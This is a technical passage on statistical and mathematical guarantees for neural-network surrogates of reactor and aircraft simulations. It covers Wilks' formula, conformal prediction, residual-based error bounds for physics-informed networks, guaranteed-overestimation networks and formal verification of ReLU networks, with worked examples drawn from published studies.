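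Wilks' formula usually gives a bound that is too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Their estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, or 41% too high. For a peak temperature with a mean of 1,000 °C and a standard deviation of 50 °C, the bound would be 1,116 °C, while the true 95th percentile is 1,082 °C. More runs reduce the excess, because the analyst can then discard the most extreme results. The second largest of 93 results also satisfies the 95/95 criterion, as does the third largest of 124.

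Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the search for the limit has a non-negligible probability of giving a higher value. By symmetry, a second set of 59 runs has an even chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. This is consistent with the formula, which gives the probability of covering 95% of outcomes, not of reproducing the same maximum. However, an analyst could abuse this variation by running two sets of 59 and reporting only the lower maximum, which would reduce the confidence from 95.2% to its square, about 90.5%.

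Safety analyses often have several limits, such as those on temperature and oxidation, and meeting each one at 95/95 does not ensure that all of them hold together at 95/95. Mendizábal Sanz's remedy is to divide each output by its limit and keep only the largest ratio, W. All the limits hold exactly when W is below 1, so the analyst can apply Wilks' formula to W alone.

### Conformal prediction from ranks

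If a surrogate produces the runs, Wilks' formula bounds the surrogate's outputs and ignores the surrogate error. A million surrogate runs would determine the 95th percentile of S almost exactly but would reveal nothing about S − C. Engineers can bound this difference with split conformal prediction:

1. Train the network on one set of runs, then freeze it.
2. Run the network and the code on n new cases and give each case a score. For a two-sided interval the score is abs(C − S). For an upper safety bound it is C − S, which is positive when the network underestimates.
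3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add this score to every future prediction to get an upper bound, or add and subtract it to get an interval.

To see why this works, suppose the engineers also knew the score of the next case. If that case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 positions in the combined list. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it occupies one of the first k positions, so

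P(next case is covered) = k / (n + 1)

With 59 scores and a 95% target, k is 0.95 × 60 = 57, and the coverage is 57/60, or exactly 95%. This target requires at least 19 scores, because with fewer, k exceeds the number of scores and the bound becomes infinite.

The argument does not require an accurate network. A poor one simply has larger scores, which lead to wider intervals.

### Two guarantees from the same 59 errors

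The 95% in the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as future cases. To find out how much one particular sample can differ from this average, let F be the unknown distribution function of the scores. The coverage of the chosen bound is F evaluated at the k-th smallest score. If the scores are independent and continuous, each value of F(score) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The coverage therefore behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a known distribution:

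coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the rank argument. The chance that a particular bound covers at least 95% of future cases also follows from counting. The 57th of 59 scores has two scores above it, so it reaches the 95th percentile only if at least three of the 59 scores do. Each has a 5% chance of doing so, and the probability of three or more is

1 − [0.95⁵⁹ + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸ + 1,711 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵⁷] ≈ 1 − (0.048 + 0.151 + 0.230) ≈ 0.57

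| Score used as the bound | Average coverage | Chance of covering at least 95% | Coverage that 95% of samples reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57th of 59 | 95.0% | 57% | 89.7% |
| 58th of 59 | 96.7% | 80% | 92.2% |
| 59th of 59 | 98.3% | 95% | 95.0% |

Taking the largest error as the bound applies Wilks' method to the surrogate's errors instead of the code's outputs. The conformal choice, the 57th smallest error, gives a tighter bound, but 43% of calibration samples lead to coverage below 95%. An engineering team usually calibrates a surrogate once and then uses it for thousands of cases. If its sample was unlucky, the lower coverage applies to all of those cases, and a guarantee that holds on average over possible samples does not prevent this.

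A larger calibration sample reduces the spread of the coverage but not the chance of falling slightly short of the target. With 999 scores, conformal prediction takes the 950th smallest. The standard deviation of the coverage falls from 2.8 percentage points to 0.7, but the chance of covering at least 95% is still only about 52%. Engineers who need a 95/95 statement can keep the conformal procedure and take the 961st score instead, which raises that chance above 95%, usually with only a small increase in interval width.

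### Exchangeable cases

The rank argument assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Wilks' formula and the Beta distribution need the stronger assumption of independence.

Surrogate studies can easily violate the assumptions behind these guarantees. Time steps from one transient are too closely related to count as separate cases, and errors on runs already used for training or tuning tend to be too small. Latin hypercube sampling spreads its points out, so it does not give the simple random sample that the formulas assume.

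Future cases may also differ from the calibration cases because of how engineers choose them. A study may concentrate on accidents near the safety limit, where the surrogate could be less accurate. Design optimisation is riskier still, because a program that searches for the lowest predicted temperature will tend to find inputs where the prediction is too low, even if such inputs are rare in the calibration sample.

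### Average coverage and coverage at one input

Even with exchangeable cases, the guarantee is marginal. It holds on average over all inputs, so coverage can be poor in some regions. Conditional coverage would require 95% coverage at every input.

Wang, Gang and Deng (2026), in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, note that exact conditional coverage is generally impossible without assumptions about the distribution, unless the intervals are trivial. This is because a finite sample contains no information about most small regions. If a region holds one case in a million, a calibration sample of 1,000 will miss it about 99.9% of the time, and the measured errors will then look the same whether the network is accurate there or wildly wrong. A method that has to work for every distribution would therefore need an enormous interval in that region. The same applies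 to every other small region, so the intervals would have to be enormous everywhere.

If the network is frozen and the code is deterministic, the error at any given input is a fixed number, and a finished band either covers it or does not. Covering the error at every input therefore means bounding the worst error, which engineers cannot do from a sample of errors alone.

Engineers can calibrate separately for each group that matters, as Nichols and colleagues did for different strengths of self-shielding, to get a guarantee for each group instead of only an overall average. Each group needs at least 19 scores for 95% average coverage, or 59 for a 95/95 bound. Engineers can also divide each error by an ensemble's standard deviation before sorting, so that the interval widens where the networks disagree. This preserves the average guarantee even if the standard deviations are poor, but it does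 not guarantee coverage at any particular input.

### When the conditions change

A surrogate calibrated under one set of conditions may lose coverage under another. Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, give a lower bound on what remains:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

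The bound weakens quickly as the two distributions diverge. In the rod-bundle study by Furlong and colleagues, only 67% of the bundle cases fell inside the input ranges of the tube data, whereas nearly all new tube tests from the same sources would. The distance between the two distributions is therefore at least about 0.33. For a model calibrated on tubes with a 95% target, the formula could guarantee at most about 62% coverage on bundles. The actual coverage might be much higher, but the calibration data would not show it.

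*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to account for the gap between a simulator and a deployed system. Such methods widen the bounds to allow for a limited amount of shift. Under the formula above, for example, engineers who can show that the distance is at most 0.03 can calibrate for 98% coverage and keep at least 95%. Justifying the 0.03 is the hard part and usually requires data from the new conditions. With enough of those data, the engineers could simply recalibrate.

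Calibration against a code also bounds only S − C, so the code's own errors still need their allowances.

### Overestimating an aircraft's braking distance

A runway-overrun alerting system has to estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. The reference models can be too large and slow to run on board, so engineers want to replace them with a neural network. If the network overestimates the distance, the crew may get an unnecessary warning, but if it underestimates the distance, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

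Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, therefore define safety as overestimating the reference model with high probability. For a reference model f, a surrogate g and a randomly drawn input X, the surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe if

P[ g(X) ≥ f(X) ] ≥ 1 − ε

One approach is to count how often the network underestimates on a calibration sample and apply Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed proportion can be from the true one. The true rate of underestimation is then at most the observed rate plus a small remainder, except with a small probability δ.

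An ordinary network fails this test badly because it underestimates about half the time. Engineers can correct this by adding a constant t to every prediction, but a bound proved for one fixed t does not apply if they use the same calibration data to choose t. Ducoffe and her co-authors give a bound that holds for all values of t at once, so engineers can choose the smallest t that leaves no underestimates in the calibration sample. This t equals the largest underestimate the network made on that sample.

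*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes an Airbus case with 544,000 training, 181,000 calibration and 181,000 test samples. Before shifting, two networks had mean squared errors of 5.3 and 5.7 but underestimated the braking distance in 55% and 53% of test cases. After shifting, the estimated rate of underestimation on the test set was at most 1 in 100,000. With δ set to one in a billion, the guaranteed rate was at most 4 in 10,000.

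The shift reduced accuracy, because one extreme underestimate sets its size for every landing. The mean squared error rose to between 94 and 142, so the typical error was roughly four to five times as large as before. The network with the lowest error was trained with a loss function that includes an estimate of the later shift. Its mean squared error was 16% to 34% lower than those of the other two shifted networks.

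Wilks' argument gives a tighter guarantee for the same shift. If no calibration case remains above the bound, the confidence condition is (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, so

ε ≈ ln(1/δ) / n = 20.7 / 181,000 ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

This is less than a third of the rate Ducoffe gives. The Bernstein bound is looser, but it also covers shifts that leave some underestimates, and engineers may choose among these shifts after seeing the data.

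The guarantee is still an average over the assumed distribution of landings. Ducoffe warns that when the inputs are drawn uniformly, the meaning of the guarantee depends on the choice of domain. If all the underestimates occurred in conditions that make up 1% of the sampled cases, an overall rate of 4 in 10,000 would correspond to a rate of 4% in those conditions. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) avoids this dependence on a distribution by guaranteeing overestimation across a whole domain.

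### Covering a whole field

The braking network predicts one number, but a surrogate may need to predict the temperature or velocity throughout a region. A neural operator takes a function as input, such as the permeability of rock at every point, and predicts another, such as the water pressure at every point. Because each prediction contains thousands of values, engineers have to decide what it means for an interval to cover the truth.

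| Type of coverage | Meaning at 90% | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled pointwise | On average, 90% of all points in all fields are inside the band | A few fields almost entirely outside the band |
| Fraction of the domain | With 90% probability, at least 90% of a field's points are inside the band | A hot spot in the remaining 10% of the field |
| Whole-function | With 90% probability, a field's overall error is below a threshold | A narrow peak that the averaging hides |
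| Simultaneous | With 90% probability, every point of a field on the grid is inside the band | An error between grid points |

Whole-function coverage can hide large local errors. In a field of 10,000 equal cells, an error of 100 °C in one cell and none elsewhere gives a root-mean-square error of only 1 °C. If a decision depends only on the highest temperature in the field, engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating the error in that maximum.

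Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, calibrate error bounds to hold over a chosen fraction of the domain. A second network predicts the size of the first network's error at each point. For each calibration field, they find the smallest factor that scales these predictions to at least the actual error at 90% of the points. They then sort the factors and take the one at the conformal rank, as with single errors.

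Stent and Boullé tested the method on flow through porous material, using 500 calibration fields and 1,000 test fields, and repeated the random split 3,000 times. Coverage clustered around the 90% target, and its variation between splits closely matched the Beta distribution after they allowed for the finite test set. An older method by Ma and colleagues reached about 98% coverage, but its bands were 1.16 to 2.37 times as wide, depending on the grid. Stent and Boullé's bands also reached the target on a harder fluid-flow problem, where the network's error was about 13%.

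Wang and colleagues calibrate for simultaneous coverage, which is much more demanding. Their network predicts ten future snapshots of a swirling fluid on a 64 × 64 grid, or 40,960 values. They divide the error at each point by a local scale and use the largest of these ratios as the score for the whole prediction. If the largest ratio is within the bound, all the others are too. The same method was used to reduce several safety limits to the single ratio W.

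To get their local scale, they trained a second network on slightly noisy copies of the training data and measured where its predictions differed from the first network's. They compared this method with four alternatives, using 200 fields for calibration and 200 for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. UQNO is the method of Ma and colleagues, with its score adapted for this comparison.

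| Method | Coverage, 90% target | Average half-width, 90% target | Average half-width, 98% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-copy scale | 90.1% | 3.29 | 4.17 |
| Constant width | 90.1% | 3.91 | 4.35 |
| Laplace approximation (a simplified Bayesian method) | 90.1% | 4.05 | 4.56 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.0% | 6.88 | 10.29 |
| UQNO | 90.2% | 8.03 | 27.21 |

All five methods reached the target, as the theory predicts, so the useful comparison is between their band widths. A constant-width band was narrower than three of the four adaptive bands. The noisy-copy scale gave the narrowest bands, which were 16% narrower than constant width at the 90% target but only 4% narrower at the 98% target. The higher target is closer to what a safety study would need. UQNO was at a disadvantage because it had to split the 800 training fields between its two networks.

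The advantage of the noisy-copy bands over constant-width bands is also uncertain. At a 96% target, the noisy-copy bands had an average half-width of 3.79 in the main comparison, but 3.41 in a later test with the same noise level and a retrained second network. That difference is about as large as the method's advantage over constant width in the main comparison. The published standard errors do not include it, because they were computed by reshuffling the data without retraining the networks.

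Another of their tests shows that coverage is a poor measure of usefulness. Without spatial smoothing of the local scale, a few values close to zero produced huge ratios, and the average half-width at the 96% target rose from 3.79 to 83.6, even though coverage stayed near the target.

Simultaneous bands can also support a 95/95 statement. With 200 independent calibration fields, conformal prediction at 95% uses the 191st smallest score, while a 95/95 bound needs the 196th. Stent and Boullé object that a simultaneous band must allow for the worst location on the grid and may be too wide to be informative. But a narrower band that may miss the worst location is not a substitute when a safety limit applies everywhere.

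### Finer grids and longer forecasts

Neural operators can predict on a finer grid than the one they trained on, which developers often present as an advantage. The conformal guarantee does not carry over to the finer grid, because the errors there come from a different distribution. When Stent and Boullé calibrated on coarser grids and let the networks predict directly on the finest one, coverage was zero in every case. The method of Ma and colleagues, which corrects for points between the grid nodes, also had zero coverage.

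Millard and colleagues calibrated the overall error of a field and found a smaller but still serious loss of coverage. For one standard equation, coverage fell to 19.9% on a finer grid, against a target of 90%. Extrapolating the trend in the error threshold from several grids raised it to 74.9%. For flow through porous material, coverage fell only slightly, from 90% to 87.8%, and the same correction restored it to the target. The extrapolation has no guarantee, so engineers who want one need calibration runs on the grid they will use.

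Forecasts that feed on their own predictions cause a similar problem. Millard and colleagues calibrated a fluid-flow network on its first step and obtained an error threshold of 0.023. They applied the same threshold to later steps, but the error of the average forecast grew from 0.014 at step 1 to 0.021 at step 5 and exceeded the threshold at step 6. The share of the network's random variations within the threshold distance of their average fell from 98% at step 1 to 36% at step 5, so in this example their disagreement gave an early warning. A guarantee over the full forecast would require calibration on complete rollouts, with one score for each.

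## Mathematical bounds on surrogate error

A sample of errors alone cannot bound a surrogate's error at every input. Engineers also need to know something about the reference model, such as how steeply its output can change, which equation it solves, or whether its output always rises with an input. If that knowledge is correct, the resulting bound is guaranteed to hold for every input, not just a stated fraction of them.

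### Sampling plus a limit on steepness

Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the code's output by at most L₁r. The number L₁ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on steepness. Let L₂ be the same limit for the network. Between a test run and a point at distance r from it, the surrogate error can then change by at most (L₁ + L₂)r, so everywhere in the domain

abs[S(x) − C(x)] ≤ maxᵢ abs[S(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ)] + (L₁ + L₂) r

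where r is now the largest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest test run.

For example, let every input run from 0 to 1, let L₁ + L₂ = 10, and suppose engineers accept a slack of 0.05 for the last term. If an output of 1 stands for 400 °C, this slack is 20 °C, as much as the whole surrogate allowance in the cladding example. The distance r can then be at most 0.005. With d inputs and a test run at the centre of each cell of a regular grid, the farthest points are the corners of the cells, and the number of runs is

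N = (100√d)ᵈ

| Inputs | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 3 | about 5 million |
| 5 | about 6 × 10¹¹ |

At one run per second, the five-input grid would take about 18,000 years. A better layout helps only a little, because each run covers a ball of radius 0.005, and covering the five-dimensional domain takes at least 6 × 10¹⁰ such balls. Giacomini and Díez describe sparse grids, which need far fewer points to fit a polynomial in many dimensions, but these grids leave large gaps, and the largest gap determines r.

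Engineers also seldom know L₁ for a simulation code. They can estimate it from the steepest slope they find between pairs of runs, but the true value may be higher. If the output jumps, as it can when boiling changes from one regime to another, no finite L₁ exists. For an interpolated lookup table, engineers can calculate the steepest slope from the entries.

L₂ is also easier to find, since the network's formula is known. Each layer's weights can stretch a difference by at most some factor, and if the slope of σ never exceeds 1, the product of these factors is a valid L₂. This product is usually much too high because the directions of greatest stretching rarely line up across layers. For example, four layers that can each stretch a difference threefold give 3⁴ = 81. Methods that compute bounds on a network's output can give a tighter L₂. But even with a perfect L₂, the bound is practical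 mainly for problems with one or two inputs.

### From a small residual to a small error

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns to satisfy the governing equations, with or without simulation data. Engineers have used PINNs for problems ranging from heat conduction to buried pipelines. A typical PINN takes time and position as inputs and predicts a quantity such as temperature. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so engineers can insert its prediction into the equation at any point and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the equation's two sides. Training reduces the residual at thousands of sampled points, along with the errors in the initial and boundary values.

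*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a small residual at finitely many samples does not guarantee an accurate solution. The residual may be larger between the samples, and the equation may amplify a small residual into a large error.

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) presents ∂-CROWN, a method that computes a guaranteed bound on a trained network's residual over the whole continuous domain, including between sample points. The paper applies it to four equations, including Burgers' equation (a simplified model of fluid flow) and an equation for diffusion and sorption. The method bounds the residual rather than the error in the solution, so engineers still need to know how much the equation can amplify the residual.

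Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, calculate this amplification for ordinary differential equations. Let the equation be x′ = f(t, x), and suppose the network's residual never exceeds δ. If f changes by at most L times any change in x, the error e satisfies

e(t) ≤ exp(Lt) e(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(L(t − s)) δ ds

With an exact starting value, the right side equals δ[exp(Lt) − 1]/L. For a residual of 0.001 over 5 time units and a growth rate L of 2, the bound is

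0.001 × (22,026 − 1)/2 ≈ 11

If errors instead decay at a rate of 2, the same calculation with −2 in place of L gives

0.001 × (1 − 0.000045)/2 ≈ 0.0005

The two bounds differ by a factor of about 22,000, although the residual is the same.

Hillebrecht and Unger's first example is x′ = −2x, whose solutions decay. Its Lipschitz constant L ignores the sign of the coefficient and equals 2, so the general error bound grows exponentially. For linear equations, they derive a second bound that replaces L with the true growth or decay rate α and multiplies the result by a constant β. For a tiny network with two hidden layers of four nodes, this bound was only slightly above the actual error.

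Their second example, a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, is nonlinear, and its bound has to use L. They divided four seconds of motion into 50 intervals, and the bound stayed above the measured difference from a reference solution in all of them. Errors in the starting values contributed most of the bound. For systems with a large L, they suggest restarting the calculation from new observations before the bound grows too much. They also warn that estimating L from too few points can give too low a value, which invalidates the bound.

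### Heat, flow and the constants in the bound

Most reactor and aircraft simulations involve partial differential equations, in which quantities vary in space as well as time. In a companion paper with the same main title, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) extended their method to linear equations of this kind. The bound adds three contributions:

error(t) ≤ M exp(ωt) × initial error + ∫₀ᵗ M exp(ω(t − s)) × residual(s) ds + boundary term

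Here ω is the growth rate of a disturbance and M allows for temporary growth. For the heat equation, the bound based on the known decay rate was 2.25 times tighter by the end of the test than the bound that assumed only that errors do not grow. For a pattern carried by a steady flow, the bound remained valid up to time 8, although the training period ended at time 4. A calibration sample from the training period could not have guaranteed a valid bound after time 4.

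The error estimate was much looser for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In a simple test flow with a known solution, it was about 100 times the actual error. It was also no longer a strict guarantee, because the network conserved mass only approximately. Hillebrecht and Unger also treated the equations' nonlinear part as a known source, although it depends on the velocity that the network predicts.

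Hillebrecht and Unger (2025), in *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, made the method usable on more complicated shapes by estimating its constants on a series of increasingly fine conventional simulation grids. They tested it on slow, viscous flow around a cylinder. The error estimate stayed above the difference between the network and a finite-element simulation, but they don't report the ratio between the two. The cylinder result also depends on the estimated constants having converged as the grids were refined. In an earlier heat-conduction test, leaving out the boundary errors made the error estimate far too low.

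The constants need as much checking as the network. Both the first 2022 paper and the 2025 paper state that the multiplying constant, β or M, can be 1 for any linear system whose matrix is diagonalisable. This is true for symmetric matrices, such as the one for the cylinder, but not in general. Consider the system

x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂

x₂′ = −2x₂

The system's matrix is diagonalisable and every solution eventually decays. Even with no residual, however, an initial error of 1 in x₂ produces an error of 25 in x₁ before both decay. With β = 1, the bound would not allow the error to exceed 1.

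The 2025 bound for a heated rod contains a smaller mistake. It multiplies the boundary error by 2/3, but the factor should be 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a network's predictions are 1 degree too high everywhere, the residual is zero and the errors at the two ends combine to √2 degrees. The published formula then gives a bound of 0.94 degrees for an error of 1 degree.

A correct residual bound limits S − M, the difference between the surrogate and the exact solution of the equations, so it covers both the network's error and the numerical error. It does not cover the discrepancy between the equations and reality. Many reactor codes also combine conservation laws with fitted formulas and switches between flow regimes, and nobody has derived suitable constants for such a bound in these cases.

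### Bounds from above and below

The residual method does not require a PINN. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, treat the surrogate as a black box, and in two of their three tests they used networks trained on ordinary finite-element solutions. Their starting point is a standard relation for well-behaved linear equations:

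c × size of residual ≤ error ≤ C × size of residual

The constants c and C come from the equation. A lower bound is useful because a high value shows that the surrogate is inaccurate. With an upper bound alone, a high value may only mean that the bound is loose.

Measuring the residual correctly requires solving an auxiliary problem, which is difficult on a complicated shape. Ernst and colleagues therefore get the upper bound by solving it on a simple shape that encloses the real one, such as a square. Solving it on a simple shape inside the real one gives the lower bound. Adding a penalty on the region outside the real shape tightens the upper bound.

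| Problem | Upper bound compared with actual error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decay equation x′ = −2x | Slightly higher | Hillebrecht and Unger |
| Navier–Stokes test flow | About 100 times, without a strict guarantee | Hillebrecht and Unger |
| Disc inside a square, no penalty | About 100 times | Ernst and colleagues |
| Disc inside a square, strong penalty | Close | Ernst and colleagues |
| Notched square, no penalty | About 10 times | Ernst and colleagues |
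| Notched square, strong penalty | Close | Ernst and colleagues |
| Time-dependent problem on a map of Arkansas | About 70 times | Ernst and colleagues |

The factor of 70 in the Arkansas problem comes from the constants c and C, so the penalty cannot remove it. If a temperature bound were equally loose, an actual error of 1 °C would require an allowance of 70 °C, the same size as the model discrepancy in the cladding example.

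For the notched square, computing both bounds took less than 0.2 seconds per shape, compared with about 927 seconds for training. The auxiliary problem has its own numerical error, so the computed upper bound can underestimate the surrogate's error if the grid is too coarse. With 128 grid divisions per side, the computed upper bound was up to 20% lower than a reference bound calculated on the true shape. This shortfall fell to 0.8% with 512 divisions and disappeared with 1,024. The method so far covers only linear equations and requires the surrogate to satisfy the boundary conditions exactly.

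Like whole-function coverage, these bounds limit an overall error and can hide a narrow hot spot. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* instead bounds the error at a chosen point. For a linear problem, let Au = b be the discretised equations, û the network's values on the grid and r = b − Aû the residual. The error is then u − û = A⁻¹r. To find it at grid point j, engineers can solve

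Aᵀz = eⱼ

where eⱼ is 1 at that point and 0 elsewhere. The error there is exactly zᵀr, so z expresses how strongly a residual at each location affects the chosen point. Finding z takes about as much work as solving the original linear system once, but engineers can reuse it for other cases with the same matrix. This gives the error relative to the discretised equations, and the paper adds a separate term for the step from the grid to the continuous solution. It also extends the procedure to nonlinear systems.

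### Overestimating at every input

The shifted braking-distance networks overestimate with high probability. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* makes overestimation certain by assuming that the reference model f never decreases when any of its inputs increases. If an output falls as an input rises, engineers can reverse that input's sign to satisfy the assumption.

The method divides the domain into boxes. In each box, let y be the corner with the lowest inputs and y′ the corner with the highest. The output anywhere in the box is at most f(y′). The network g must also be non-decreasing, and its prediction at the low corner must be at least the true value at the high corner. For any x in the box,

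g(x) ≥ g(y) ≥ f(y′) ≥ f(x)

The proof therefore requires checking only one inequality per box. Engineers make the network non-decreasing by allowing only non-negative weights and choosing a function σ that never decreases. They train it with a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, then check every box. If any inequality fails, they enlarge the network and train it again.

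Suppose an aircraft needs 833 m to stop from 50 m/s and 1,200 m from 60 m/s. If one box covers this range of speeds, the network must predict at least 1,200 m at 50 m/s, which is 367 m too much. A box from 50 to 51 m/s, where the true distance is 867 m, reduces the minimum overestimate at 50 m/s to 34 m. Smaller boxes make the bound tighter, but on a regular grid the number of boxes again grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

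An adaptive version splits a box only where f changes substantially. In a two-input example, this reduced the number of boxes from 22,500 to between 3,315 and 14,898, depending on the tolerance.

The method works whether engineers can run the reference model at any input or have only a fixed data set. With a fixed data set, they cannot calculate f(y′) directly, so they use the smallest known output among data points whose inputs are all at least as high as those of y′. This is still a valid upper limit, but it can be loose where data are sparse.

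In the main test, neural networks replaced a six-input aircraft simulation whose output determines whether the aircraft may take a certain action. If a network overestimates the output, the aircraft takes the action less often, but never when the simulation would rule it out. All the networks had four layers of 64 neurons.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Test cases overestimated | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
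| Ordinary network | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Network trained on outputs raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Guaranteed network, regular grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Guaranteed network, adaptive boxes from data | 445.7 | Not given | Yes |

The guarantee increased the error about 94-fold compared with the ordinary network. A likely reason is the coarse grid, since 150,000 points in six dimensions leave only about seven levels per input. The guarantee adds little error relative to the raised network, but that network's increase of 300 is about 90 times the ordinary network's error, and a much smaller increase might have passed the same tests. The paper calls the results acceptable for the application but does not give the output's units or range, so readers cannot judge how much performance the aircraft loses.

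The network stores about 17,000 numbers, roughly a tenth of the data set's size. Engineers could also use the same method to train a second network that is guaranteed to underestimate the reference model. The reference model's output would then lie between the outputs of the two networks at every input.

The guarantee depends on f being non-decreasing. Braking distance plausibly increases with speed and weight, but peak cladding temperature can be highest for a pipe break of intermediate size. For such a model, the corner of a box where every input is largest may not have the highest output, and the proof fails.

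### Why learning theory gives loose bounds

Generalisation bounds from learning theory limit the average error on new cases using the error on the training data. They require neither a governing equation nor a limit on steepness, but they must allow for the possibility that training chose a network that fits the data by luck. In a simple version, errors range from 0 to 1, training can produce any of K different networks, and the N training cases are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

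average error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

A network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln K is about 222,000. With 1,000 training runs and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 10.5, which makes the bound useless because the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 44 million runs.

More refined bounds measure complexity in other ways, such as by compressing the trained network and counting the remaining bits. If engineers could compress the 10,000 weights to 5,000 bits in total, the last term would still be about 1.3 with 1,000 runs. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* noted in 2021 that generalisation bounds were very pessimistic compared with observed performance, and that engineers commonly train networks on far fewer examples than the theory requires.

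A separate test set avoids most of this penalty. Once training has finished, there is only one network to assess, so K = 1. The test error replaces the training error, and with 1,000 independent test runs the last term falls to 0.039. Both versions bound only the average error, not the worst case.

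## Formal verification of the trained network

Once training has finished, a network is a fixed formula with known weights. A program can analyse that formula directly, without sampling inputs or assuming anything about how training works. Formal verification means proving by computation that the network has a stated property for every input in a region:

S(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

Here X is the region of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Engineers usually describe X with a range for each input and Y with linear inequalities, such as "the score for a left turn is higher than the score for doing nothing".

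The reference model does not appear in this statement. Verification programs cannot analyse a large simulation code together with the network, so they cannot prove that S − C is small everywhere. Engineers instead prove properties that a good surrogate should have. If the reference model is a decision table, however, they can write its entries into the property.

### Two units by hand

Most verification programs handle networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), for which σ(h) = max(0, h). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input x and two such units:

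y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The output y is 0 for negative x, rises with x from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 2.

The simplest method computes an interval for each unit's output, layer by layer. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound of 2 combines x = 2 in the first unit with some x below 1 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x. Splitting the range of x into six pieces of width 0.5 reduces the highest upper bound to 1.5, which completes the proof.

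Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. Over this range, the first unit's output never exceeds 2(x + 1)/3, the straight line between its values at the two ends. The second unit's output is never less than 2(x − 1)/3. Therefore

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3

This proves the property without splitting, but the bound depends on the slope of the lower line. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, though slopes of 0 and 1 both give an upper bound of 2 again.

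To find the exact maximum, a program can consider two linear cases for each unit. The unit is either off, with h ≤ 0 and output 0, or on, with h ≥ 0 and output h. With two units, there are four combinations of cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x |
| On | On | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 1 |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

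The highest output in any case is 1, so the property holds with room to spare.

### Searching the cases

Larger networks have too many combinations to list, so programs pass the search to a constraint solver. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows a common encoding. If h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the solver represents the unit's output z with a variable d that can only be 0 or 1:

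z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ ud, z ≤ h − l(1 − d)

These inequalities force z = h when d = 1 and z = 0 when d = 0. The program then adds the opposite of the desired property, here y > 1.5, as a constraint. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the corresponding input is a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds throughout the region.

Bounds make this search much shorter. If the lower and upper bounds on h are both positive or both negative, the unit has only one case and needs no d. Many programs therefore alternate between the two techniques. They compute bounds, split a unit or an input range where the bounds are inconclusive, and compute tighter bounds for each part. Some use polytopes (shapes with flat sides) instead of intervals as they work through the layers, because a polytope can represent two units rising and falling together.

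Bound propagation alone is incomplete. It can prove a property, but its result is inconclusive when the bounds are too loose. An exact search is complete, meaning it eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample.

### Why exact checking is NP-complete

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

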